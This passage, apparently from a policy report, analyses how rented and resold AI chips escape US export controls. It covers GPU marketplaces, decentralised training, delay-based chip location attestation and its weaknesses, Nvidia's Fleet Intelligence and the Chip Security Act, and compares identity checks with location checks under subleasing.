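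The platforms that Aw and others used relied on smart contracts, agreements that software records and carries out on a blockchain. A string of letters and numbers represented each party, and the buyer paid in cryptocurrency. Aw said even he might not know who the buyer was. He and others said Chinese AI companies often bought through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere, which further hid their identity.

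This anonymity probably had limits in practice. Globes reports that operators like Aw often built clusters with a particular customer's needs in mind, and Aw was planning another for a Singapore company that he knew had a Chinese parent. Building a cluster to order requires discussing it with someone, so Aw may have known names that the smart contract kept out of the record.

The same account describes a Shanghai start-up that could not rent from Amazon. A former employee said the start-up instead used a decentralised GPU service, which arranged more than 400 H100 servers in a Californian data centre to train its model. The former employee found the service similar to an ordinary cloud but riskier, because flaws in the blockchain system might expose code and data, and it would be hard to hold anyone responsible.

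With eight chips per server, the Brisbane cluster had about 2,400 H100s and the Californian one about 3,200. Both were several times larger than a cluster of 758 H100s, which is now enough to exceed the US threshold. Each cluster was on a single site, even though the companies involved described their business as decentralised.

Lawyers told reporters in 2024 that the buyers, sellers and brokers were not breaking any law. BIS now disagrees about some leases from that period, and the Brisbane deal might fail BIS's test if the Beijing company used more than half of the data centre. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre in Australia that knowingly served a Chinese company on this scale would need a licence, but one in California would not.

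GPUs have also become harder to rent since 2024. Some of the 2024 platforms grew by finding new work for computers that a slump in cryptocurrency had left idle. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) described high prices and "almost no availability" by early 2026. Brokers can still build clusters for customers who want to stay anonymous, but they have to compete for chips with customers willing to give their names.

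### When the chips are false

A marketplace can also be wrong about its hardware. In April 2024, io.net, which rewards GPU owners with tokens, discovered a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many participants. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect to the network, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

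The attackers wanted a larger share of the tokens that io.net was about to give away. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that they used virtual GPUs, and that a leak of user identifiers let them show fake machines on io.net's public list. After io.net tightened its security, the number of active GPU connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024). The 10,000 figure was probably too low, because genuine owners who had not restarted and updated their software also dropped out.

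The fake GPUs were more useful for collecting rewards than for cheating renters, because a customer would soon notice that nothing ran on them. Automatic performance tests like Vast.ai's should catch the crudest fakes. But io.net's public count was evidently a poor measure of how much computing power customers could rent.

The number of GPUs a marketplace advertises can be misleading even when there is no fraud. GPU.net, a marketplace that combines the offers of 42 providers, advertised 121,000 GPUs. Nanos, Nishball and Patel (*GPU.net*) tried to rent the more powerful versions of the H100 and H200, but all of them appeared to be unavailable. They eventually got one H100 of a slower type and two less powerful L40S chips.

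### How many chips can a renter get?

In *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* (2026), Vast.ai reports nearly 20,000 GPUs in 5,000 machines, from more than 1,000 owners. That is an average of no more than about 20 GPUs per owner. By comparison, Sacra, an investment research company, says the neocloud CoreWeave has more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centres.

Vast.ai's total of 20,000 chips includes gaming cards and doesn't show how many are H100s or better. If all of them were H100s, they would provide about 317 million TPP, or 26 times the threshold. Because some are gaming cards, the true figure must be well below that unless many of the chips are newer than the H100. In an undated comment on Vast.ai's website, one European data centre operator said that only one eight-chip H200 server with the secure-cloud label was available in Europe.

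A renter who wants connected chips has fewer options. Vast.ai arranges clusters on request. For clusters of more than 32 servers, it introduces the customer directly to the owner, which gives the owner a chance to ask who the customer is. At eight chips per server, 32 servers hold 256 chips. That many H100s provide about a third of the threshold, but the same number of Nvidia's newer B300s would exceed it.

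Prices can be low. Sacra gives about $1.74 an hour for an H100 on Vast.ai if the renter accepts that the owner may interrupt the work, and around $6.16 per chip on CoreWeave's eight-chip servers. GPU.net advertised H100s at $2.15. These figures are undated, and the shortage may have pushed prices up since. CoreWeave's higher price is also not directly comparable, because it is for chips in clusters suitable for large jobs.

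The next table compares these pools by how many useful operations they can perform each second. The H100 rows use Heim and Egan's assumptions. The rows on Templar, folding@home and the leading data centre come from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Templar is a network for training models over the internet, and folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates proteins.

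| Pool of computing power | Useful operations per second | Compared with 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s, just over the US threshold | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 |
| Templar, late 2025 | 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 3 times |
| folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 8 times |
| Vast.ai, if all 20,000 GPUs were H100s | 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 26 times |
| A leading AI data centre, late 2025 | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1,000 times |

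In 100 days, that data centre could perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, enough for a frontier training run. Even 20,000 H100s in one building would need more than ten years to do the same. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because Epoch AI assumes the data centre uses 8-bit numbers, which chips process about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Heim and Egan had in mind.

### Why scattered chips are slow to train a model

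Having enough chips doesn't help much if they can't communicate quickly. In an ordinary training run, the chips combine their results and update the model several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

The connections between servers in an AI data centre carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits at best, about a thousand times less, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain. Epoch AI works out what would happen if someone trained DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), over typical home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each update would require sending and receiving a 32-bit number for every parameter:

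*2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days*

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last some 5,000 years.

Machines on a marketplace may also become unavailable. In a conventional training run, one failed chip can stop all the others. Avraham and colleagues point out that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, even though it controlled all the machines. A renter who depends on dozens of independent owners would have less control and should expect more interruptions.

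### What had decentralised training achieved by 2026?

Researchers have found ways to reduce the communication. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the combined changes. The sites can also compress what they send, or divide the model so that each machine holds only a few layers. But copies trained separately drift apart, which makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that a DiLoCo run across 10,000 sites might need six times as much computing as a centralised run to reach the same performance.

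*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies, which can use these methods to combine several of their own data centres, and communities, which can use them to train models over the internet. A marketplace renter would be closer to the second group. The table shows three such runs. The last column uses a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a short piece of text) in the training data.

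| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s, approved participants | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 machines over 40 days, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

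The communication methods used for Covenant-72B kept the chips busy about 94.5 percent of the time, with each contributor training for 20 minutes and then exchanging compressed updates for about 70 seconds. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model performed about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, though the comparison is not fully controlled. Pluralis-8B used much less suitable hardware, and contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the run achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre.

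These results are impressive for slow connections but small beside what one data centre can do. Under Heim and Egan's assumptions, 758 H100s could perform all the operations used to train Covenant-72B in about 18 days. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet up to the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the computing used for leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. It estimated that the computing used in these runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but it does not expect them to catch up this decade because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

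Covenant-72B also shows that people can pool chips without knowing each other. At least 70 participants contributed, and the organisers counted them by blockchain identifiers that could be transferred between people. The system tested whether each contribution improved the model, and it ignored the poor ones. If each of the 20 contributors had the minimum of eight B200s, together they provided less than half the US threshold. A similar group could therefore train a model of this size for a Chinese company without passing the threshold, even if BIS treated all their sites as linked.

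### Which uses suit a marketplace?

Marketplace GPUs are best suited to inference, if the model is small enough to run on one server. If a renter puts copies on 50 unconnected machines and one owner withdraws a machine, the other 49 keep running. A single server is also enough to adapt many existing models to a new task, or to train a small model from scratch.

Marketplaces could also help with part of training larger models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems many times, and a training program updates it to favor whatever worked. Much of the computing goes into producing these attempts, and separate machines can produce them using a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that produced the attempts used four times as much computing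 as those that updated the model.

For export controls, the main concern is therefore a company that combines many small rentals. Suppose a restricted-country company rents 700 H100s from 35 Vast.ai owners, 20 from each. No site comes near the threshold, and the company can use the chips for inference without connecting them. At $1.74 per chip-hour, it would pay about $890,000 a month.

Vast.ai would find it hard to miss a customer that large. It reported in early 2026 that its monthly revenue had passed $1 million for the first time, from more than 14,000 paying customers. If that revenue counts only Vast.ai's 25 percent share, customers were paying about $4 million a month in total, or less than $300 each on average. The restricted-country company could divide its rentals among 100 accounts, but each would still spend about $8,900 a month, about 30 times the average. Start-ups may well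 spend that much too, so Vast.ai could not treat every such account as suspicious. The restricted-country company would need about 3,000 accounts to keep the spending on each one no higher than average.

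## How does chip location attestation work, and what does resale do to it?

Location attestation tests an owner's claim about where a chip is by timing a signal to the chip and back. A marketplace may not know whether such claims are true, even if it checks its renters carefully. The test needs no information about customers, so a new lease or reseller doesn't affect the measurement. But resale can change who keeps the necessary software running and who has to explain why a chip has stopped responding.

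### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning works badly for locating chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals use the delay on a network connection instead.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chip location attestation would work. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number the server has never used before. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the signature back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and records how long the reply took. Because the challenge is new each time, nobody can replay an old reply from a computer near the server.

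The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than

*speed of the signal × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had 5 milliseconds to reach the chip, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km at the fibre speed, or 1,500 km at the vacuum speed. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and the routers and chip take time to process the message.

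Suppose that the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore.

| Round trip | Maximum distance in fibre | Maximum distance in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Shanghai? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Only with a connection faster than ordinary fibre |
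| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) defends the method by arguing that added delay expands the area where the chip might be, which is itself a warning sign. If the owner of a chip in Malaysia deliberately slowed its replies from 2 milliseconds to 40, the measurement would no longer rule out Shanghai, and the chip would look suspicious even though it had never left Malaysia. Smugglers who had moved the chip to Shanghai would need to make its replies faster than light allows, since light takes about 25 milliseconds to get there and back.

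Measuring from one landmark narrows the chip's location to a circle, and measuring from several narrows it to the area where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes calculating a single position from these distances as a technical challenge in itself. Export officials often don't need a single position, since they mainly want to check that the chip isn't in China.

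### Tests of the method

By July 2025, a small team of data-centre security specialists had demonstrated the method on an H100. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), they built the prototype in a few weeks from publicly available software. Transformer reports that they used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so they didn't have to build their own network.

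The prototype is good evidence that an H100 already has the hardware the method needs, but weaker evidence of the method's accuracy. The Foundation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (nearly 100 km), but this is for delay-based methods in general. It considers that enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy", which seems optimistic near borders. Only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, so an error of 100 km could easily put a chip in the wrong country. That wouldn't matter much to an official looking for chips in China, but it would if an export licence named a particular data centre.

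*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a location test on a rented cloud GPU. The researchers measured round-trip times to the machine from points around the world and checked them against its true location and 11 false ones, all data-centre sites elsewhere. The timings were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, which left three possible sites.

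In the same experiment, one of the 169 measuring points that responded reported a round trip of under a millisecond, though its registered location was much too far away for that to be possible. Its operator had registered the wrong location. The researchers could discard this result because it conflicted with so many others, but a system with only three or four measuring points would have fewer results to compare it with.

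### How could someone defeat the check?

Dorsey says that attackers can only add delay, which is true relative to the physical limit. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that smugglers could use private fibre and other fast connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. Suppose that on ordinary connections around Singapore, a 10-millisecond round trip usually means that a chip is about 500 km away. A smuggler with a direct private cable could get the same result from a chip nearly 1,000 km away. Officials could avoid this mistake by always assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, but they would then have to consider a larger area. Landmarks close to the declared data centres would help, because a very short delay leaves little room for error at either speed.

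Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an attacker who took over a landmark could falsify its measurements. A stolen key would be equally serious, because if smugglers copied the key from a chip in Shanghai, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could sign in the chip's place and reply on time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that would, for example, destroy the chip if someone tried to extract the key. It estimates that the enclosure would take perhaps one to two years to develop, and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Even without an enclosure, smugglers would have to steal a separate key for every chip, which would be a lot of work for a cluster of several thousand.

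Disconnecting a chip so that it doesn't respond is much easier. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, broken or in storage. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, whose staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the owner of 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year. If 200 of them stopped responding in the same week, ordinary breakdowns probably wouldn't explain it. However, the method doesn't help before installation, because chips on a ship or in a warehouse can't respond either.

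Someone therefore has to follow up when chips stop responding. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could ask an owner to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Inspectors could also visit the data centre, but owners can deceive them. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas of servers they had already shipped to China. Having the chips sign a challenge would be a better check than reading the stickers, because a non-working replica can't sign one.

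### What does Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence report?

Nvidia already has software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that could support these checks. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centres keep their GPUs working, and stressed that the GPUs themselves contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service is free to chip owners, data-centre operators and cloud tenants.

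The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send readings to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia's technical description, the readings include power use, temperature, performance and errors. Fleet Intelligence can also check a GPU's identity and whether anyone has tampered with its configuration. The GPU signs measurements using a certificate stored on the chip, and Nvidia compares them with the values it expects. This check works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

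A signature proves which chip replied, but not where that chip is. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes how customers group their machines into "compute zones", such as data centres, states or countries. A new machine is unassigned until the customer chooses its zone, so the zone only shows where the customer says the machine is.

Nvidia has also developed a way to estimate a chip's location from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits. A BIS official who reads a Fleet Intelligence report will need to know whether the location was measured or the operator typed it in.

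The readings go to Nvidia's cloud service, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The customer who enrols the machines sees the dashboard, receives the alerts and produces the reports. That customer can also mute alerts and decide how long the service keeps the data. These features suit a maintenance tool better than one meant to catch the customer breaking the law.

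While Fleet Intelligence was optional, anyone with something to hide could refuse to install it, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that Southeast Asian providers had to enrol to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the tool for all neoclouds from outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audited them. It also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

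Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at that point, about as many as Tencent reportedly agreed to lease from Oracle alone. The new requirement will raise the number, but Nvidia has given no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not disclosed any penalties. The requirement would also appear not to cover foreign companies that buy chips only for their own use, or Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia, since Oracle is an American company.

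### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Unlike Nvidia's policy, the Act would apply to every maker of the chips it covers.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits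 or inventories at the approved site also count. The Commerce Department could therefore implement the Act without measuring any delays, even though people often describe it as a tracking bill.

The department would also have to make a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, or when there is evidence of tampering. The rule would allow a reasonable time to repair faults. BIS would therefore learn about chips that had stopped reporting their location, as well as those known to be in the wrong place.

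Rehman's main complaints are that owners could prepare for "periodic" inspections by moving incriminating equipment, and that the deadlines are too long. Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. The 2025 version gave the department 180 days to impose the basic requirement, while the newer version gives it a year. The newer version also allows two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might not be compulsory until about four years after the Act passes.

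Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet passed this one. If the Act becomes law that month with its one-year deadline intact, the basic requirement might not apply until December 2027.

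### What do the chip makers object to?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the Act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, as saying that Nvidia's representatives privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

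The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development work are better evidence than a private conversation, and they make it hard to call the basic method infeasible. It is fairer to call it untested, because nobody has published a trial on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it.

Opponents also said that the original 180-day deadline was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. If so, Nvidia could update the firmware without redesigning the chip. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure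 would buy only about 21 B300 systems at the international price of about $600,000 each. But these estimates don't include investigators to follow up when chips stop responding, who could easily cost more than the servers.

Chip makers also fear that foreign customers will stop trusting them. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, and customers elsewhere might suspect that chips that can prove their location could also be used to spy on them or be switched off remotely. Nvidia said in response to tracking proposals, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Supporters of the Act reply, correctly, that the delay method requires neither a kill switch nor access to the customer's data, but foreign customers may worry more about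 what the US government will require next.

### What changes when someone sublets or sells the chips?

When the Singapore company in the earlier example sublets its 2,000 chips, the round-trip time to a landmark does not change, because the chips and cables have not moved. It would also stay the same if the sublease passed through five more intermediaries.

Resale affects who is responsible for the measurement more than it affects the measurement itself. Nvidia's new requirement applies to neoclouds, but a neocloud may lease its cluster from an investor and rent out whole servers as bare metal. The neocloud then has to run Fleet Intelligence even though it neither owns the chips nor controls the software on them. If the chips stop reporting, the investor, the neocloud and the customer may each expect another to deal with it.

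Ownership records are more likely to become inaccurate after a sale than after a lease, because a lease doesn't change the owner. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia's chips often pass through a few large distributors and then a worldwide network of small resellers. They propose a central registry of chips and their owners. The committee's version of the Act would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but according to Rehman it would not require this. If a chip stopped responding after two unrecorded sales, BIS would first contact a company that no longer had it.

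Good records would also help innocent owners. In April 2026, the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended the company's contract, according to Tom's Hardware. If a company has to move its servers after losing a lease, they will stop responding to location checks, possibly for weeks, and then respond from somewhere else. Stolen servers would also stop responding, so BIS would need a record of the move to tell the difference.

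It is less clear whether the Act would require anyone to report a sublease. ZDNet Korea says the reporting rule would cover unapproved changes of end user as well as unapproved movements. The passage Rehman quotes mentions only diversion to a destination of concern and tampering. On the narrower reading, the Singapore company's sublease would not trigger a report as long as location checks kept placing the chips in Malaysia.

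### A subleased server

A tenant that rents a whole server as bare metal can erase its disks, which removes the monitoring agent. If the Singapore company's 2,000 chips are in servers of eight, 250 servers could disappear from the owner's dashboard on the first day of the sublease without anyone moving a chip. The second company could reinstall the agent, but if it enrolled the servers under its own account, the alerts would go to that account instead of the owner's.

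The owner can deal with this in the lease by requiring every tenant to keep the agent running and to put the same condition in any sublease. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal would rely partly on firmware in the chip, which should remain if the disk is erased. The chip would still need a network connection to the landmark, so the owner would also have to stop tenants from blocking it.

If the software fails anyway, the owner can send someone to the building to count the servers and get signatures from the chips. The owner doesn't need the second company's help to confirm where the chips are.

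### A virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a physical server, called the host. The renter controls the virtual machine and the provider controls the host. Resale interferes least with location attestation when compute is rented as virtual machines, because the provider can run the agent on the host, and no customer or reseller has the access to remove it.

A reseller has a harder time checking the provider. It may have promised its customers that their data will stay in Malaysia, but it can't install anything on the host. The test that ruled out nine of 11 false locations is encouraging because the researchers ran it without special access to the host, so a reseller could do something similar from its own account.

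However, the result would apply only at the time of the test. If the provider restarted the virtual machine in another data centre, the reseller would have to measure again. The provider also controls the network that carries the replies, so a dishonest provider could have a computer in Malaysia answer for a machine elsewhere, unless the reply had to include something only the GPU could produce.

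### A card in someone's home

Fleet Intelligence supports only data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia's requirement applies to neoclouds, so neither would normally cover an individual who lists a gaming card on a peer-to-peer marketplace. The marketplace could run its own timing tests, but it would have no signature from Fleet Intelligence showing which card replied. An owner in China could therefore route the connection through a computer in Malaysia, which would answer the landmark quickly while the card did the work in China.

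Home internet connections also make the measurement less useful. If the connection adds 20 milliseconds to the round trip, the maximum possible distance, calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum, grows by 3,000 km. A measurement from a landmark in Singapore could then fail to rule out that a chip is in China, even if an honest owner has it in Malaysia.

Many of these cards are not subject to the same export restrictions, which makes this gap less serious. Chinese companies bought more than 1 million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A government that permits such sales has little reason to track the same models in people's homes. But some private owners list data-centre GPUs. If one of these disappears from a marketplace, the owner may have sold it or stopped renting it out, and has no duty to tell the marketplace which.

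### Older and second-hand chips

The roughly 18,000 H200s that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered are Hopper chips, so Fleet Intelligence could monitor them but could not check their signatures. The H100 prototype suggests that this limit is in Nvidia's software, not the hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a firmware update could make it possible to locate chips already abroad. But their owners would have to install the update, and those with smuggled chips have a strong incentive not to.

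Nvidia also has less influence over buyers of used chips. A company that buys used H100s from a closing data centre may never deal with Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller intended to divert the chips. US officials may also need another government's cooperation to see a foreign reseller's records.

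The Chip Security Act could apply to some older chips, because the committee's version covers transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. If one Malaysian company sold its H100s to another after the requirement took effect, the chips would need a security mechanism, which could be a periodic inspection if their software was too old to support any other kind. BIS already treats some changes of user as transfers, so a new sublease might also trigger the requirement if BIS interpreted the Act the same way. Chips that stayed with the same owner and user would remain exempt, including any that had reached the wrong country before the requirement began.

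## Does the layered market weaken identity checks more than location checks?

A check can weaken by becoming less accurate or less relevant. A provider's customer file is inaccurate if it lists a tenant that left three months ago, and the provider can correct it by asking the same customer again. A file that correctly lists a tenant that has sublet every chip is accurate, but it is little help in finding out who is using the chips. To find that out, the provider needs evidence about a different company, which it may not know exists.

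The main comparisons of customer checks with controls on chips, by Heim and Egan and by Avellar and Grunewald, do not follow a cluster through a series of subleases. The example below does, using invented companies. Its conclusions are inferences from how the two checks work, not published findings.

### One cluster in four situations

Company A owns 1,024 H100s in a Malaysian data centre, in 128 servers of eight. It leases them to B, a neocloud, which subleases them to C, whose client D uses them. D has its headquarters in China. Together the chips provide

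*1,024 × 15,832 ≈ 16.2 million TPP*

which is 35 percent more than A may knowingly provide to D without a licence. Suppose that A checks B's identity and owners carefully, and that the chips answer location challenges from a landmark server in Singapore.

In the first case, C hides D, and all 1,024 chips stay in Malaysia, where the location check correctly places them. A's file on B is entirely accurate. B knows about C, which claims to be doing its own research. A needs a licence to serve D, but nothing in its file on B or in the location record would prompt it to apply for one.

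Suppose instead that D is open about its identity and A has a licence to rent it the chips in Malaysia, but someone at the data centre ships the servers to D's own building in Shanghai. The customer files remain accurate because D is still the user, and D has no reason to complain that the machines have gone. But the chips either stop responding to the landmark server or respond too slowly to be in Malaysia, so the location check reveals a problem that the customer files do not.

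In another version, the chips stay in Malaysia and B sells its lease to a second neocloud, E. C and D carry on as before. Unless the lease requires A's consent to the sale, A's file still names B, which no longer holds the lease. The location results don't change, though alerts about silent chips may still go to B. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a licence for many transfers of advanced chips within Malaysia. It isn't obvious that selling a lease counts as a transfer when no server moves. If BIS decided that it did, someone would have to disclose the sale to apply for a licence.

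Finally, C lists the cluster's servers individually on a marketplace. D rents 96 of them through 12 accounts, with eight servers each. D's 768 chips just exceed the threshold, but each account has only 64, or about 1 million TPP. The location check still places the servers in Malaysia, except for any whose renters have erased the monitoring software.

| Situation | Identity check reports | Identity check misses | Location check reports | Location check misses |
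|---|---|---|---|---|
| D is hidden; chips stay | B is A's customer (correct) | D, and the need for a licence | All chips in Malaysia (correct) | D |
| D is known; chips move to Shanghai | D is the user (correct) | The move | Chips silent, or too slow to be in Malaysia | Where the silent chips are, and who moved them |
| B sells its lease to E | B is A's customer (now wrong) | E | All chips in Malaysia (correct) | The sale |
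| Servers listed on a marketplace | Many small, apparently separate accounts | That 12 of them belong to D | Most chips in Malaysia; some silent | D, and whether a silent server has moved |

In these examples, the location check sometimes returns no result, but it never reports a wrong location. A's file becomes wrong when B sells the lease, and is correct but unhelpful when C hides D. The table can't show how often these cases occur in the real market.

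### Why resale does more damage to the customer file

A learns about D only if D tells C the truth, C passes it on to B, and B passes it on to A. In the earlier calculation, with each of these three steps 70 percent reliable, A got the right name only about a third of the time. The round-trip time measured in a location check doesn't depend on any of these steps.

Contracts also change more often than buildings. Suppose that B finds a new subtenant every quarter and the subtenants change clients every month, which makes 16 changes a year. If A has a 90 percent chance of hearing about each change, the chance that it hears about all of them is

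*0.9<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.19, or 19 percent*

Supplier A might catch up on its identity checks at the next change, but until then it would be supplying a company it knew nothing about. A landmark server, by contrast, can repeat its location measurement every day, and a new client requires no extra work.

Resale therefore makes identity checks less accurate but has little effect on the accuracy of location checks. If a government wants to keep advanced computing power from Chinese companies, a chip's location began to matter less as soon as those companies could rent chips abroad. That was already true when Tencent leased directly from Oracle. Adding B and C to the chain doesn't make the location any less relevant, but it does make A's customer file less relevant, because under a direct lease the file would have named D.

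### How researchers rate the two checks

Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based location checks "High" for effectiveness and enhanced customer checks "Medium". They rate a method "High" if even well-resourced, state-linked organisations would find it difficult to evade, and "Medium" if it provides meaningful assurance but a sophisticated organisation could get around it.

These ratings seem to support the view that location checks are more robust, but they are the authors' judgements, not test results. They also measure success at different tasks. A location check can be good enough at detecting moved chips to justify its "High" rating and still be useless for finding D.

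The "Medium" rating also doesn't fully apply to rental. Avellar and Grunewald mainly discuss chip exporters and argue that customer checks work before a sale but cannot provide continuing monitoring. A chip seller may never hear from its customer again, but a landlord such as A invoices its tenant regularly and can repeat its questions, which is why Heim and Egan thought continuous verification was possible for rented computing power.

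Of their proposals, the closest to a check on rental is a "compute provisioning audit", also rated "Medium". An auditor would use billing records and cluster logs to add up how much computing a provider had supplied to each customer. In the example, an audit of A would find that B had used 1,024 H100s. It would identify D only if auditors also examined B's and C's records.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods so that evading all of them is harder. A location check would run continuously, and an anomaly would trigger a video inspection or a visit. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, also presents location checks as one mechanism to combine with others.

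Writers mainly concerned with rented chips tend to ask for more information about customers. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls inadequate oversight of cloud operations a "glaring gap". *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the US government needs customer verification or something similar, both to enforce its existing policies and to learn how companies get around them. This emphasis is reasonable, since customer checks address renting and location checks address smuggling.

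### A correct location can give false reassurance

Location attestation never showed who was using a chip, so resale could not remove that information. It is robust partly because a chip's location is easier to establish than its user's identity.

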